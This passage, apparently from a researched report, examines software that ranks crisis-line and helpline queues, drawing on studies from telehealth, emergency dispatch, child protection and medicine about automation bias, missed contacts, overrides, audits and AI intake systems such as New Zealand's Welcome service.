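Milne and colleagues also warned that moderators who rely on the to-do list may stop looking elsewhere, making them more likely to miss a post wrongly marked green. To guard against this, they set the software to favour sensitivity and let ordinary forum members add urgent posts to the list. A crisis line could also favour sensitivity, but it couldn't rely on users to flag urgent messages because people waiting in its queue can't see each other's messages.

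### CMD-1: crisis messages at a telehealth company

Crisis Message Detector-1 (CMD-1) ran at Cerebral, a US company that provides online mental health care to adults rather than young people. Patients can message their care team about anything from appointments to medication. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) defined a crisis message as one that indicated possible thoughts of suicide or of killing someone else, domestic violence, or self-injury.

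The system and the staff worked in sequence:

1. Every ten minutes, a script collected the latest messages.
2. A filter set aside any message that contained none of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages.
3. A model scored the rest and posted those above the threshold to the crisis specialists' chat channel, with a link to the patient's record.
4. A specialist read each one and clicked a button to record whether the flag was appropriate. The company stored these answers so that it could retrain the model.

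Staff also helped to set the threshold. Six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists estimated how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis message, and the team settled on 20. If a missed crisis is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and *p* is the probability that a message is a crisis, flagging is the better choice when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*. This happens when *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The team used a lower threshold of 1%.

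A crisis line would need its own ratio of acceptable false alarms to people found. At Cerebral, a false alarm took a specialist a moment to read, but on a crisis line it also delays everyone further back in the queue. In the invented service, moving from the middle threshold to the low one added about 33 false alarms for each extra person found, so a limit of 20 would rule out the low threshold.

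In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, of which about 0.5% were crises. CMD-1 had a sensitivity of 97.5%. Its specificity was 97.0% for messages that passed the word filter and would be above 99% for all messages. Specialists received roughly 25 flags a day, a third of them false alarms (a positive predictive value of 66%). Results were similar for patients aged 18 to 21, the youngest Cerebral treated, but this group sent only about 40 crisis messages.

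The sensitivity figure is probably too high. The researchers learned of a missed message only if other staff noticed it and told a specialist, and assumed that no other unflagged message was a crisis. The paper also gives two different counts of the crisis messages that the word filter set aside, 4 and 28. With the higher count, sensitivity would be about 93%.

Specialists reviewed flagged messages a median of 8 to 13 minutes after patients sent them, depending on the day. Most of that time was spent waiting for the script's next run, and specialists typically reviewed a flag within a minute of its appearing. Before CMD-1, the average response time was over nine hours.

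Comparing an average with a median exaggerates the improvement, because a few messages left overnight can raise an average a lot without changing the median much. The later figure also covers only the time until a specialist clicks the button, which may be before anyone has contacted the patient. The real gain was probably still large, since messages that used to wait among thousands of routine ones now reached a specialist in minutes.

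### What faster responses leave untested

Neither study measured whether the people who wrote the messages were safer or felt better as a result. Milne and colleagues suggested surveying forum members before and after such a system starts, and Swaminathan and colleagues suggested studying hospital admissions and emergency department visits.

The studies also can't settle how a crisis line should weigh one person's wait against another's. At ReachOut, green posts got slightly faster replies after training than before launch, and more of them got a reply, but the forum had also gained volunteers. Swaminathan and colleagues did not report whether unflagged messages waited longer.

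Both systems cut waits from hours to minutes, whereas the software in the queue example saves a flagged contact about 15 minutes. Neither study tested a saving of that size in a live conversation.

### Effects on staff

Ranking can give counsellors a more severe caseload. Suppose 400 of the invented service's 1,000 daily contacts leave before anyone answers. If counsellors answer in order of arrival and people leave at random, counsellors speak to about 30 of the 50 people at imminent risk. If the software puts all 138 flagged contacts first and only unflagged people leave, counsellors speak to about 47. The software is meant to help reach those 17 extra people, but the same counsellors now have over 50% more imminent-risk conversations. These conversations also cluster at busy times, when a counsellor may take one flagged contact after another.

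There appears to be no public study of whether software ranking increases strain on counsellors. Childline's experience isn't evidence about ranking, but it gives an idea of how hard high-risk conversations are on volunteers. Barry Larker told the New Statesman that the toughest conversations are those that end abruptly, and that it can take weeks to hear what happened after Childline raises a case. Volunteers can talk in a debrief room after a shift. Yearly turnover was once 30%, and Larker has been trying to cut it to 20%.

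In a 2024 survey of more than 3,100 volunteers at the text services Crisis Text Line, Shout, Kids Help Phone and spunout, 96% said the work had given them more resilience and a greater sense of wellbeing, according to Crisis Text Line. The survey covered only recently active volunteers, so it left out those who had stopped because they found the work too distressing.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after many of them have proved false. Cerebral's specialists reviewed their flags quickly throughout October 2022, which suggests they were keeping up, but one month is a short test and quick reviews may not be careful. On a crisis line, a counsellor has to talk with the person to find out that a flag was wrong. If counsellors can see the flag and more than two in three prove false, as in the invented service, some may begin to ask about suicide less thoroughly.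 Hiding the flag would avoid this but would also withhold a useful warning. It is unclear whether Crisis Text Line and Shout show counsellors the flag.

Counsellors also face the consequences of rankings they can't see. A volunteer who reaches a boy after 40 minutes may not know whether everyone was busy or the software misjudged his first message, but must still respond to his anger about the wait. Shout reports that its dissatisfied texters often mentioned long waits and slow replies. A supervisor responsible for the live conversations may likewise be unable to tell why one texter has reached a counsellor and another is still waiting.

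Software now assesses volunteers as well as texters. After analysing the conversations behind these complaints, Shout built automatic monitoring that picks out volunteers for extra feedback. Nguyen and colleagues want to identify volunteers who are unlikely to improve, so that they get help sooner. Given a volunteer's early and later conversations, their best model was right 65% of the time about whether the volunteer had improved, compared with 50% for guessing. A supervisor who relied on it alone would misjudge about one volunteer in three.

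## Do staff catch the software's mistakes?

Staff can correct a false alarm far more easily than they can find a missed contact. Counsellors answer flagged contacts first, so they discover a false alarm within minutes, once they have asked enough to see that the person is in less danger than the software estimated. In the invented service, the seven missed contacts look like the rest of the 862 that the software did not flag. A counsellor discovers each one only on reaching it, which in the queue example is about 17 minutes later than if the software had flagged it.

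Oversight is simpler where a person sees each output before it takes effect. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) describes a WhatsApp crisis line in India where an AI tool drafts replies and the counsellor accepts, edits or rejects each one. A triage ranking, however, takes effect as soon as the software assigns it, whether or not anyone has looked at it.

No controlled study in a youth crisis line appears to have measured how often staff catch contacts the software missed. The closest evidence is sparse and comes from emergency dispatch, child protection and medicine. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* found five studies of support for dispatch decisions, only one of which was a randomised trial.

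### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error it causes. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong alarm despite evidence against it. People can also ignore a tool too readily after seeing it make mistakes, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

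If the software misses a contact and staff leave them at the back of the queue, the result is the same as an omission error, but automation bias may not be the cause. Crisis Text Line's counsellors could not see the queue in 2016, so they could not notice anyone in it. Automation bias matters more for supervisors who can see the queue, and for counsellors during a conversation. A counsellor who knows that a contact has no flag may ask about suicide less carefully.

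Experience would encourage counsellors to trust a missing flag. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that people rely more on systems they have seen to be accurate. In the invented service, 855 of the 862 unflagged contacts are not at imminent risk, so a counsellor who trusts the missing flag is right more than 99% of the time.

### Correct alerts that dispatchers ignored

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen, which are answered by nurses and paramedics. Each second, the software estimated the probability that the call was about a cardiac arrest. When the probability passed a threshold, the software could show an alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

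Between September 2018 and December 2019, the researchers randomly divided the calls that the software suspected were cardiac arrests into two groups. In one group the dispatcher saw the alert, and in the other the software recorded the alert but did not show it. The researchers then removed false alerts and certain other calls, which left 654 confirmed arrests:

- With the alert, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%).
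- Without it, they recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%).

The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Dispatchers in both groups also took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest.

Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. If the dispatchers who saw alerts had acted on every one, they would have recognised the 22 arrests their group missed, and recognition would have come about 20 seconds sooner.

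The dispatchers had reasons to be sceptical. In the group that saw alerts, 82% of the alerts were false. The tool also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. Acting on every alert in both groups would have found 54 more cardiac arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances to false alarms, or about 28 for each extra arrest. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have given dispatchers more training.

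Alert fatigue could lead a counsellor to dismiss a correct flag. A ranked queue avoids part of this problem because the software moves a flagged contact forward without anyone's agreement, but the counsellor could still dismiss the flag once the conversation starts.

The trial is less informative about missed contacts. Because it included only calls that the software had flagged, it can't show whether dispatchers overlooked more arrests when the software raised no alarm. Dispatchers also had little reason to be reassured by the absence of an alert, which could mean that the software had not flagged the call, that the call was in the group without alerts, or that the software was not running.

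Dispatchers may find the same calls difficult as the software does. By a rough calculation from the published figures, they recognised 92% of the 654 cardiac arrests in the trial but only about 57% of the other 456 that the software processed. The comparison is loose because the second group mixes arrests the software missed with calls the researchers excluded for other reasons. If people and software also find the same messages difficult on crisis lines, staff who read unflagged messages will miss some of the people the software missed.

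### Overriding the software in an ambulance queue

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two Swedish dispatch centres that is the closest match to a crisis line's queue. The patients were adults whom a nurse had assessed by phone as needing an ambulance, but not urgently. When an ambulance became free and at least two of these patients were waiting, the dispatcher asked the software to compare them.

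In half the cases, chosen at random, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score. The dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and decided who should get the ambulance. Staff could override the software. The dispatcher repeated the comparison each time another ambulance became free.

Spangler and colleagues judged each decision by the patients' vital signs when help arrived. Across 1,245 comparisons, the ambulance went to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases with the software's advice and 62.5% without it. Random choice would have done so in 55.7%. The improvement with the software is only just statistically significant, and the researchers warn that a different random seed in their method for filling in missing data could have made it non-significant.

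Dispatchers followed the software in 80.9% of cases and overrode it in roughly 126 cases. Always following it would have raised the share of correct decisions to 72.2%, a net gain of about 26 correct decisions. Some overrides probably corrected mistakes, but more replaced a right choice with a wrong one.

The software also marked its choices red for high confidence and orange for low. It was right in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones. Dispatchers could have used the colors to decide when to override the software, but they followed it about equally often at both confidence levels.

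The overrides may have been better than these figures suggest, because a nurse may know something important that doesn't appear in vital signs. The comparison with full compliance was also not originally planned. Even so, giving staff the power to override doesn't guarantee better decisions. The software in this trial also had far more information than three short text messages provide, because it used each patient's answers to a structured interview and the nurses' notes.

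### Child protection staff who corrected wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a natural experiment created by a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the child protection hotline there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool scored most reports from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. The score estimated how likely the children were to be removed from home or reported again. For some of the highest scores, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

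Because of the fault, the tool sometimes read items in a family's record as zero when they were not. It therefore showed some scores that were too low and others that were too high. The researchers later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had decided:

- **Scores that were too low:** among reports shown with a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the rest.
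- **Scores that were too high:** staff investigated 66% of all reports that carried the label requiring a supervisor's approval. Where the label was a mistake, they investigated 57%. In the lower score bands, they showed no clear sign of correcting scores that were too high.

Later visits to the families supported these decisions. Among investigated reports in the 11 to 15 band, more than half of those scored too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

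Staff therefore caught the equivalent of missed contacts, and the evidence for this is clearer than the evidence that they corrected false alarms. They could catch these errors because every report reached a person, whatever its score. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well.

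On a crisis line, by contrast, a contact is usually missed because the young person has not yet written about the danger. The study also treated the tool's intended score as correct, although that score could be wrong about a family.

#### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in a Colorado county. In a trial of 4,681 children, they randomly chose whose scores staff could see. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They heard the full report read aloud before looking at the score, which they were free to ignore.

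Children whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. A wider index of harm also fell modestly. The overall rate of investigation did not change, so the benefit came from choosing different families to investigate. Grimon and Mills estimate that staff with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, although the trial had no group in which the software decided by itself.

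The staff had information that the tool lacked, because the tool left out the current allegation and relied mainly on the family's history. A supervisor reading a crisis line's queue usually has no such advantage, since the software has already processed the same few messages. But the supervisor may still understand a joke, new slang or a local reference that the software misreads.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

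In medical experiments, researchers can plant errors and count how often experts accept them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being given suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
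|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If counsellors behave similarly, newer volunteers would be the most likely to accept a wrong priority.

General training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. About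 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The doctors' AI course was almost as long as the 25 hours of training that Shout's volunteers receive for the whole job.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and right advice corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial of AI support for diagnosing lung disease from tissue samples, in which accuracy fell in only 0.6% of observations after pathologists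 saw the AI's answer.

Two differences may explain the gap. The lung software was wrong in about 2% of observations, whereas 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study were deliberately wrong. The pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment had also made their own estimate first, so they already had one to rely on when the AI disagreed.

Explaining an AI's answers does not reliably help people catch its mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that showing the reasons for an answer doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers. In a randomised study summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), visual explanations also did not remove the effect of biased advice.

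Warnings tied to the individual case look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light rating each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The Swedish dispatchers had a similar colour signal but did not appear to use it. One possible reason is that their signal came from the same software that gave the advice, while the doctors' traffic light came from three other language models.

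In all these experiments, the expert was looking at the case. The results are therefore useful evidence about a counsellor already in a conversation, or a supervisor reading a message beside its score, but not about a contact that nobody has opened.

### Safeguards against missed contacts

Many proposals for human oversight focus on the decisions that look most serious. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026), a simulation of hospital outpatient queues, recommends that a senior nurse confirm the ranking of every patient whom the software places in the top two levels of urgency. This would catch false alarms but miss patients whom the software wrongly ranked below those levels. To find them, the paper also recommends reassessing anyone who waits too long and auditing the rankings against what happened to patients. It did not test any of these three checks.

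Nobody appears to have published a test of the following safeguards on a crisis line that ranks its queue. The argument for each is based on the evidence above and on arithmetic.

#### Reading unflagged messages

In the invented service, one in 123 unflagged contacts should have been flagged. Reading all 862 unflagged contacts for 30 seconds each would take about seven hours a day. That is roughly one extra shift, although the work would be heaviest at night, when contacts bunch together.

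The reader could check far fewer contacts by starting with the unflagged ones that scored highest. In the earlier threshold example, 137 contacts fall between the middle and low thresholds, including four of the seven missed contacts. A reader could check all 137 in a little over an hour and move up only the people who seem to be in danger, whereas lowering the threshold would move all 137 to the front of the queue. The other three missed contacts have lower scores, so the reader should also check a random sample of the rest.

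Staff would probably do better if they judged each message before seeing its score. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw an AI prediction at the start of a task, and those with less time were less likely to adjust enough when it was wrong. In another experiment, people under time pressure answered faster when they saw the AI's advice first, and were about as accurate. Neither experiment involved experts in the task, so a service would have to find out for itself whether judging messages first was worth the extra time.

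#### A maximum wait

A service can set a waiting limit, such as 20 minutes, after which any contact moves to the front of the queue. This protects people whose messages contained no signs of risk that the software could detect, even if staff don't spot the mistake.

The difficulty comes at busy times. In the queue example, if counsellors answered in order of arrival, about 35% of people would wait more than 20 minutes with 10 contacts an hour, and about 81% with 12. At the higher rate, most of the queue would reach the limit, and the service would be close to answering in order of arrival when ranking matters most.

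A limit could instead prompt a person to read what the contact has written and decide whether to move the contact up, as recommended in the outpatient simulation. The limit also needs to be short, because most people who had to wait at Open Up left before a counsellor was free.

#### Ranking again when new messages arrive

Software could score each new message, as Crisis Text Line once planned, without taking any staff time. While people are waiting, new messages should probably be able to raise their priority but not lower it. A boy who first writes that he wants to die and then "sorry, forget it" may be embarrassed, and software that scored the second message as lower risk would move him back in the queue. With this rule, some false alarms would stay at the front, including messages from people who exaggerate to get a faster answer, as some did at Open Up.

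#### Easy overrides

Overrides made decisions worse on balance in Sweden, but in Pennsylvania they corrected many wrong scores. A service can reduce the risk from wrong overrides by making it easier to move a contact up than down. For example, a supervisor could move a contact up with one click but need a colleague's agreement to move one down. Moving one person to the front delays each person she passes by one conversation, or 4.8 minutes on average in the queue example, while moving someone down could leave a person in danger waiting much longer.

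Allegheny County similarly required staff to get approval to drop a high-scoring report, but not to investigate a low-scoring one. Staff still dropped about a third of the high-scoring reports, so the extra step did not stop them from disagreeing with the software.

Staff must also feel safe overriding the software. Emergency doctors at a US children's hospital, interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, worried about the legal consequences of going on record as disagreeing with a recommendation. A service can learn whether overrides help by recording the reason for each one and what the counsellor later found.

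#### When the software fails or demand surges

The Copenhagen software processed only 74.7% of emergency calls during the trial because its servers were too small. The dispatch centre kept working because dispatchers answered every call. Counsellors on a crisis line that shows them only the next person would have no order to follow if the ranking stopped, so the line needs a backup rule in advance. The simplest is order of arrival, which Open Up went back to when it suspended its chatbot.

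A partial failure is harder to notice. In Allegheny County, the faulty queries returned zero instead of an error, so families with missing information looked like families with no history. On a crisis line, a contact the software failed to score could likewise look like one it scored as low-risk. The service should mark such contacts as unscored and have someone read them.

During a surge, a service may be tempted to raise the threshold so that fewer people enter the priority queue. This increases the number of missed contacts when they wait longest. Staff can sort contacts by hand instead only if they know how. Volunteers who have always received the next contact automatically would need to practice before a surge.

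#### Audits

Staff at Copenhagen's emergency service could count the cardiac arrests that the software missed, because a national registry lists them regardless of how the call was handled. Crisis lines have no such list, so they have to look for missed contacts among the people the software did not flag.

Suppose the invented service re-reads a random sample of 100 of the day's 862 unflagged conversations, seven of which are missed contacts. Of the 862 conversations, 762 are outside the sample, so the chance that a given missed contact is outside it is 762 ÷ 862. For the next one, it is 761 ÷ 861, because one place outside the sample is taken. Continuing in this way for all seven gives the chance that the sample contains none of them:

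(762 ÷ 862) × (761 ÷ 861) × … × (756 ÷ 856) ≈ 0.42

The audit therefore finds nothing 42% of the time. The table gives the other possible results and what the service would conclude from scaling each one up to all 862 conversations. The true sensitivity is 86%.

| Missed contacts in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated number missed that day | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 0 | 100% |
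| 1 | 39% | About 9 | 83% |
| 2 | 15% | About 17 | 71% |
| 3 or more | 4% | 26 or more | 62% or lower |

Finding no mistakes in a sample is weak evidence that the software made none. Even if the software had missed 24 people that day, 5% of samples would contain none of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the seven, the service would have to re-read about 300 conversations.

A service can combine small daily samples to get a useful estimate of sensitivity. If it sampled 100 conversations a day for 30 days, it would expect to find about 24 of the month's 210 missed contacts, and its estimate would usually fall between about 82% and 91%. As with reading the queue, sampling more heavily from contacts that came close to a flag would find more missed contacts for the same effort, provided the service corrected for the uneven sampling in its calculations.

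A service that already collects counsellors' ratings of every answered contact can compare them all with the software's flags. This works better than checking a sample, because the result doesn't depend on which contacts happen to be chosen. The Swedish researchers similarly compared patients' risk scores with their later vital signs at regular intervals. Early in the trial, these comparisons suggested that the software might be getting worse, and the researchers retrained it on newer data.

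These ratings can still be wrong if a counsellor didn't ask about suicide, and automation bias makes that more likely when counsellors can see that a contact has no flag. A service can hide the flag until the counsellor has saved a rating. It can also check the ratings by having someone who has seen neither the flag nor the rating re-read a small random sample of contacts.

Neither method covers people who leave the queue before anyone answers. Suppose again that 400 of the invented service's contacts do this, all of them unflagged. They would include about three of the seven people at imminent risk whom the software missed. The service would then have ratings for only 47 of the 50 people at imminent risk, 43 of them flagged, and would calculate a sensitivity of 91% instead of 86%.

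The service still has the messages from those 400 people. Reading them would take a little over three hours, at 30 seconds per person, and would find anyone whose messages the software had misread. To identify people who left before mentioning suicide, the service would have to follow up with them.

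## What changes when an AI system talks to the young person first?

Ranking software uses what a young person has written to set her place in the queue. While she waits, she gets little more than automatic greetings. New Zealand's mental health helpline, 1737, now appears to fill that wait with an AI system that asks people why they got in touch and tries to keep them calm. The system's questions affect what she writes, and its replies may affect whether she stays.

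Whakarongorau Aotearoa, the telehealth provider that runs the 1737 helpline, planned to launch an AI system called Welcome in May 2026 on 1737's text line and on the web chat it runs for Women's Refuge. Welcome is not a youth service, since 1737 is open to anyone in New Zealand. But in the helpline's first two months, more than half of the people it helped made contact by text, and many users were young, according to Scoop's *National mental health helpline, two months on* (2017).

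### What Welcome asks and what it passes on

Microsoft's *Whakarongorau Aotearoa / New Zealand Telehealth Services launches AI welcome service* describes the sequence. Microsoft supplies the AI technology.

1. Welcome tells the person that they are interacting with AI.
2. It asks for their contact details and their reason for getting in touch.
3. It checks how they are doing and reflects back what they have written.
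4. If they agree, it offers breathing techniques or other non-clinical support. It does not give clinical guidance or medical advice.
5. A counsellor joins and receives the background that Welcome has gathered.

People can refuse the conversation with the AI and wait in silence, according to RNZ's *AI tool to assist with telehealth mental health calls*. None of the public accounts explains whether people who refuse wait longer.

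Anna Campbell, Whakarongorau's chief support services officer, told McBeth (2026), in *Whakarongorau builds AI-powered Welcome service*, that until now counsellors have started each contact without knowing who the person is, why they are there or how urgent the situation is. Whakarongorau tested the Welcome service with staff, partner services and people who had experienced mental health problems. The accounts do not mention any teenage testers.

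Welcome collects the kind of information that ranking software uses, but no public account describes it changing the order of the queue. Whakarongorau has a separate plan to use AI to assess urgency. Scoop's *Whakarongorau Celebrates Major Evolution In Mental Health Support With AI Concierge Platform* gives the example of a 16-year-old in a rural area who completes the assessment by text or phone, and can then chat with a peer supporter or book a video call with a clinician. In November 2025 the mental health minister, Matt Doocey, told RNZ that Health New Zealand's AI governance group would approve the project to make sure nobody misused people's information. He was answering a question about privacy, not about whether the assessment judges urgency correctly.

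### Did it launch, and what happens if someone discloses danger?

Welcome appears to be in use. On 3 December 2026, 1737's website listed "guided support while you wait", in which the Welcome Service stays with people until they are ready to connect with a counsellor. The description invites people to "talk with us online" and doesn't mention AI. A teenager who had read only that page would learn that Welcome uses AI from its first message.

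Whakarongorau has not published any results. Useful results would include how many people refuse the conversation, how many leave before a counsellor joins, and whether counsellors' conversations have become shorter. Campbell told McBeth that the organisation would judge Welcome by connection and care, not by efficiency. But the share of people who leave before a counsellor joins also measures safety, because some of them may be in danger.

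There is also no public account of what Welcome does when someone writes that they plan to end their life tonight. The 1737 website describes the service as "not a crisis team" and directs people in immediate danger to the emergency number, 111. Welcome could repeat that advice, alert a member of staff, or move the person to the front of the queue. These responses would have very different results for a girl who texted because she couldn't risk being overheard on the phone. She could still tell the AI about a plan even though it is limited to writing non-clinical support.

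### When AI intake helps the queue and when it hurts

*When AI Listens First* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a helpline where everyone first talks to a generative AI system, which may pass them to a human counsellor. The AI is meant to identify risk and give emotional support. People may have to wait for a counsellor, and some give up. The results are theoretical, and no helpline has tested them in a trial.

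Making the AI better at either job does not always make the helpline better. This is clearest with emotional support. When people give up waiting, the queue gets shorter for everyone else. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites a busy call centre where 3.1% of callers hung up, which cut the average wait from 8.8 seconds to 3.7. An AI system that comforts people into staying therefore makes the queue longer.

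The queue example from earlier can show roughly how large this effect is. In its busy period, the service receives 12 contacts an hour, can handle 12.5 and answers in order of arrival. Suppose that each person gives up after a random time, as in the standard Erlang-A queueing model, and that this time averages 20 minutes. Then suppose that talking to an AI system raises the average to 60 minutes.

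| | No AI | AI makes people willing to wait longer | AI also lets counsellors handle 10% more contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who leave | 24% | 16% | 13% |
| Average time in the queue, including people who leave (minutes) | 4.8 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| Chance that a person who refuses the AI leaves | 24% | 36% | 30% |

With the AI, more people reach a counsellor, but the average time in the queue doubles. The last row shows one person who chooses to wait in silence while everyone else talks to the AI. She is still willing to wait only 20 minutes on average, but the people ahead of her drop out less often. She is therefore more likely to leave than before the service introduced the AI, even if it saves counsellors' time. If many people refused to talk to the AI, the effect on each of them would be smaller.

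These numbers are invented, and a service would have to measure its own. Few could do so now, because they would need to know how long people are willing to wait with and without the AI. *From Waitlists to Well-Being* (Cai, Likvornik and Zychlinski, 2026) uses queueing theory to study AI support for people on waiting lists for therapy. It is also theoretical, and a wait for therapy is much longer than a wait in a text queue.

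#### Screening errors and comfort

Screening errors have more serious consequences when the AI decides who reaches a counsellor. If the AI fails to recognise that a young person is at high risk, they reach a counsellor late in a ranked queue, but may never reach one in a service where the AI keeps talking to everyone it considers low-risk.

Emotional support from the AI can make a young person in danger more or less likely to reach a human. A young person who feels comfortable may write more, which gives the AI a better chance of identifying the danger. But they may also feel just calm enough to keep chatting without ever asking for a person.

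A lower threshold catches more people at risk, but it also sends more false alarms to counsellors. If they are already busy, the wait grows and some people in danger will leave, so a more cautious AI could make a helpline worse.

*When AI Listens First* also asks how developers should divide their effort between the two jobs. Under mild conditions, it is best to put all of it into one. Which one depends on how effective the AI is at each and how much the two jobs reinforce each other. Economists call this a corner solution because the best choice lies at one end of the range.

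A youth service should not take this surprising result literally, because an AI system built only to comfort people will still receive messages about suicide that the service must act on. The finding is more useful as a warning against assuming that an AI system that does a bit of both is the safe compromise.

*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, the research on an Indian WhatsApp crisis line, goes further than Welcome. It suggests that willing clients could talk to an autonomous AI counsellor, with a person available if needed, while everyone else talks to a human. The researchers did not test this or compare it with human counselling. Young people's choice may also be less free if the alternative is a 40-minute wait.

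### How the oversight problem differs from ranking

A supervisor can check a ranking model's score against the young person's message, but when an AI conducts the intake, its questions partly shape that message.

Suppose the 15-year-old who texts at one in the morning has a suicide plan but writes only that she has had a row with her mother. The AI replies that arguments at home can be upsetting and offers a breathing exercise, which she accepts. The counsellor who joins 20 minutes later gets an accurate account of the argument but doesn't learn about the plan. If the AI had asked whether she was thinking about suicide, she might have mentioned the plan, or she might have closed the conversation.

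Errors are also harder to study when the AI system talks to the young person first. A service can test a new ranking model on last year's messages, but it can't test a new set of questions that way, because nobody knows how last year's texters would have answered them. To find out which questions work better, the service would have to randomly assign live contacts to different versions, which needs careful supervision when some of those people are suicidal.

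#### What the counsellor inherits

Whakarongorau has not explained whether counsellors can read the whole exchange or only a summary. A summary can leave out a sentence that a counsellor would have noticed. The krisenchat test showed that a model's conclusion can fail to reflect a suicide plan mentioned earlier in the same output. A counsellor who saw only the conclusion would start the conversation falsely reassured.

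Staff may instead stop reading the AI's notes. *CAIA in Practice* (2026), a field evaluation of an AI assistant for email counselling, found that errors in the generated text quickly undermined counsellors' trust. The evaluation did not involve real clients, so it can't show how this loss of trust would affect them.

The AI's summary can also go out of date. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, points out that a person can move toward crisis and back again within a single conversation. What the AI recorded may no longer be true when a counsellor joins twenty minutes later.

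A cautious service would therefore show counsellors the original messages and still have them ask about suicide directly, which uses up some of the time that AI intake is meant to save. Someone also has to monitor the AI's conversations. An AI system can talk to everyone in the queue at once, and on a busy night that could be far more people than the staff on duty could follow. The service would have to rely on software to alert staff, and that software would also miss some contacts and raise false alarms.

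AI intake has one clear advantage for oversight. People who leave the queue have usually written only a few short messages. If they talk to an AI system first, they will often have written much more, and Welcome also asks for contact details. With permission, a service could use the messages and contact details to find people it should have reached and follow up with them.

### What young people think of AI intake

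*Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues, 2026) reports on online workshops with 32 young people in Australia. The participants discussed and tested Mia, a chatbot that the researchers had first designed for professionals in youth mental health services. Some tried to break it with vague or difficult questions and messages in other languages.

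The participants thought a chatbot could help at intake by completing the first assessment, drafting an initial safety plan and sparing people from retelling their story to each new professional. Some thought young people who were nervous about asking for help might find it easier to start with a system that would not judge them. The participants did not want a chatbot to replace clinicians, and feared that services might use it to justify giving people less access to them.

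They expected the chatbot to recognise when someone was in danger and direct them to a crisis service. They also wanted to know what happened to their data. They proposed keeping the conversation itself private unless the young person chose to share it, and giving clinicians only the AI's summaries and risk warnings.

Giving the counsellor only a summary of the conversation would protect privacy, but it would remove the best way to catch the AI's mistakes. The counsellor couldn't tell if the AI had misread a joke or left out a plan. A crisis line could ask at the start for permission to share the messages with the counsellor. Most people would probably agree, since they contacted the service to talk to a counsellor, though the workshops did not test this.

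Participants also wanted to see whatever the clinician saw. Some worried that a warning about their own risk could upset people or put them off getting help, but most thought hiding it would be worse.

These views come from a small group of adults. The 19 who answered the follow-up survey were aged 18 to 30, with an average age of 25, and most had experienced mental health problems. The workshops were about youth services in general, so they can't show what a 14-year-old wants from a crisis line.

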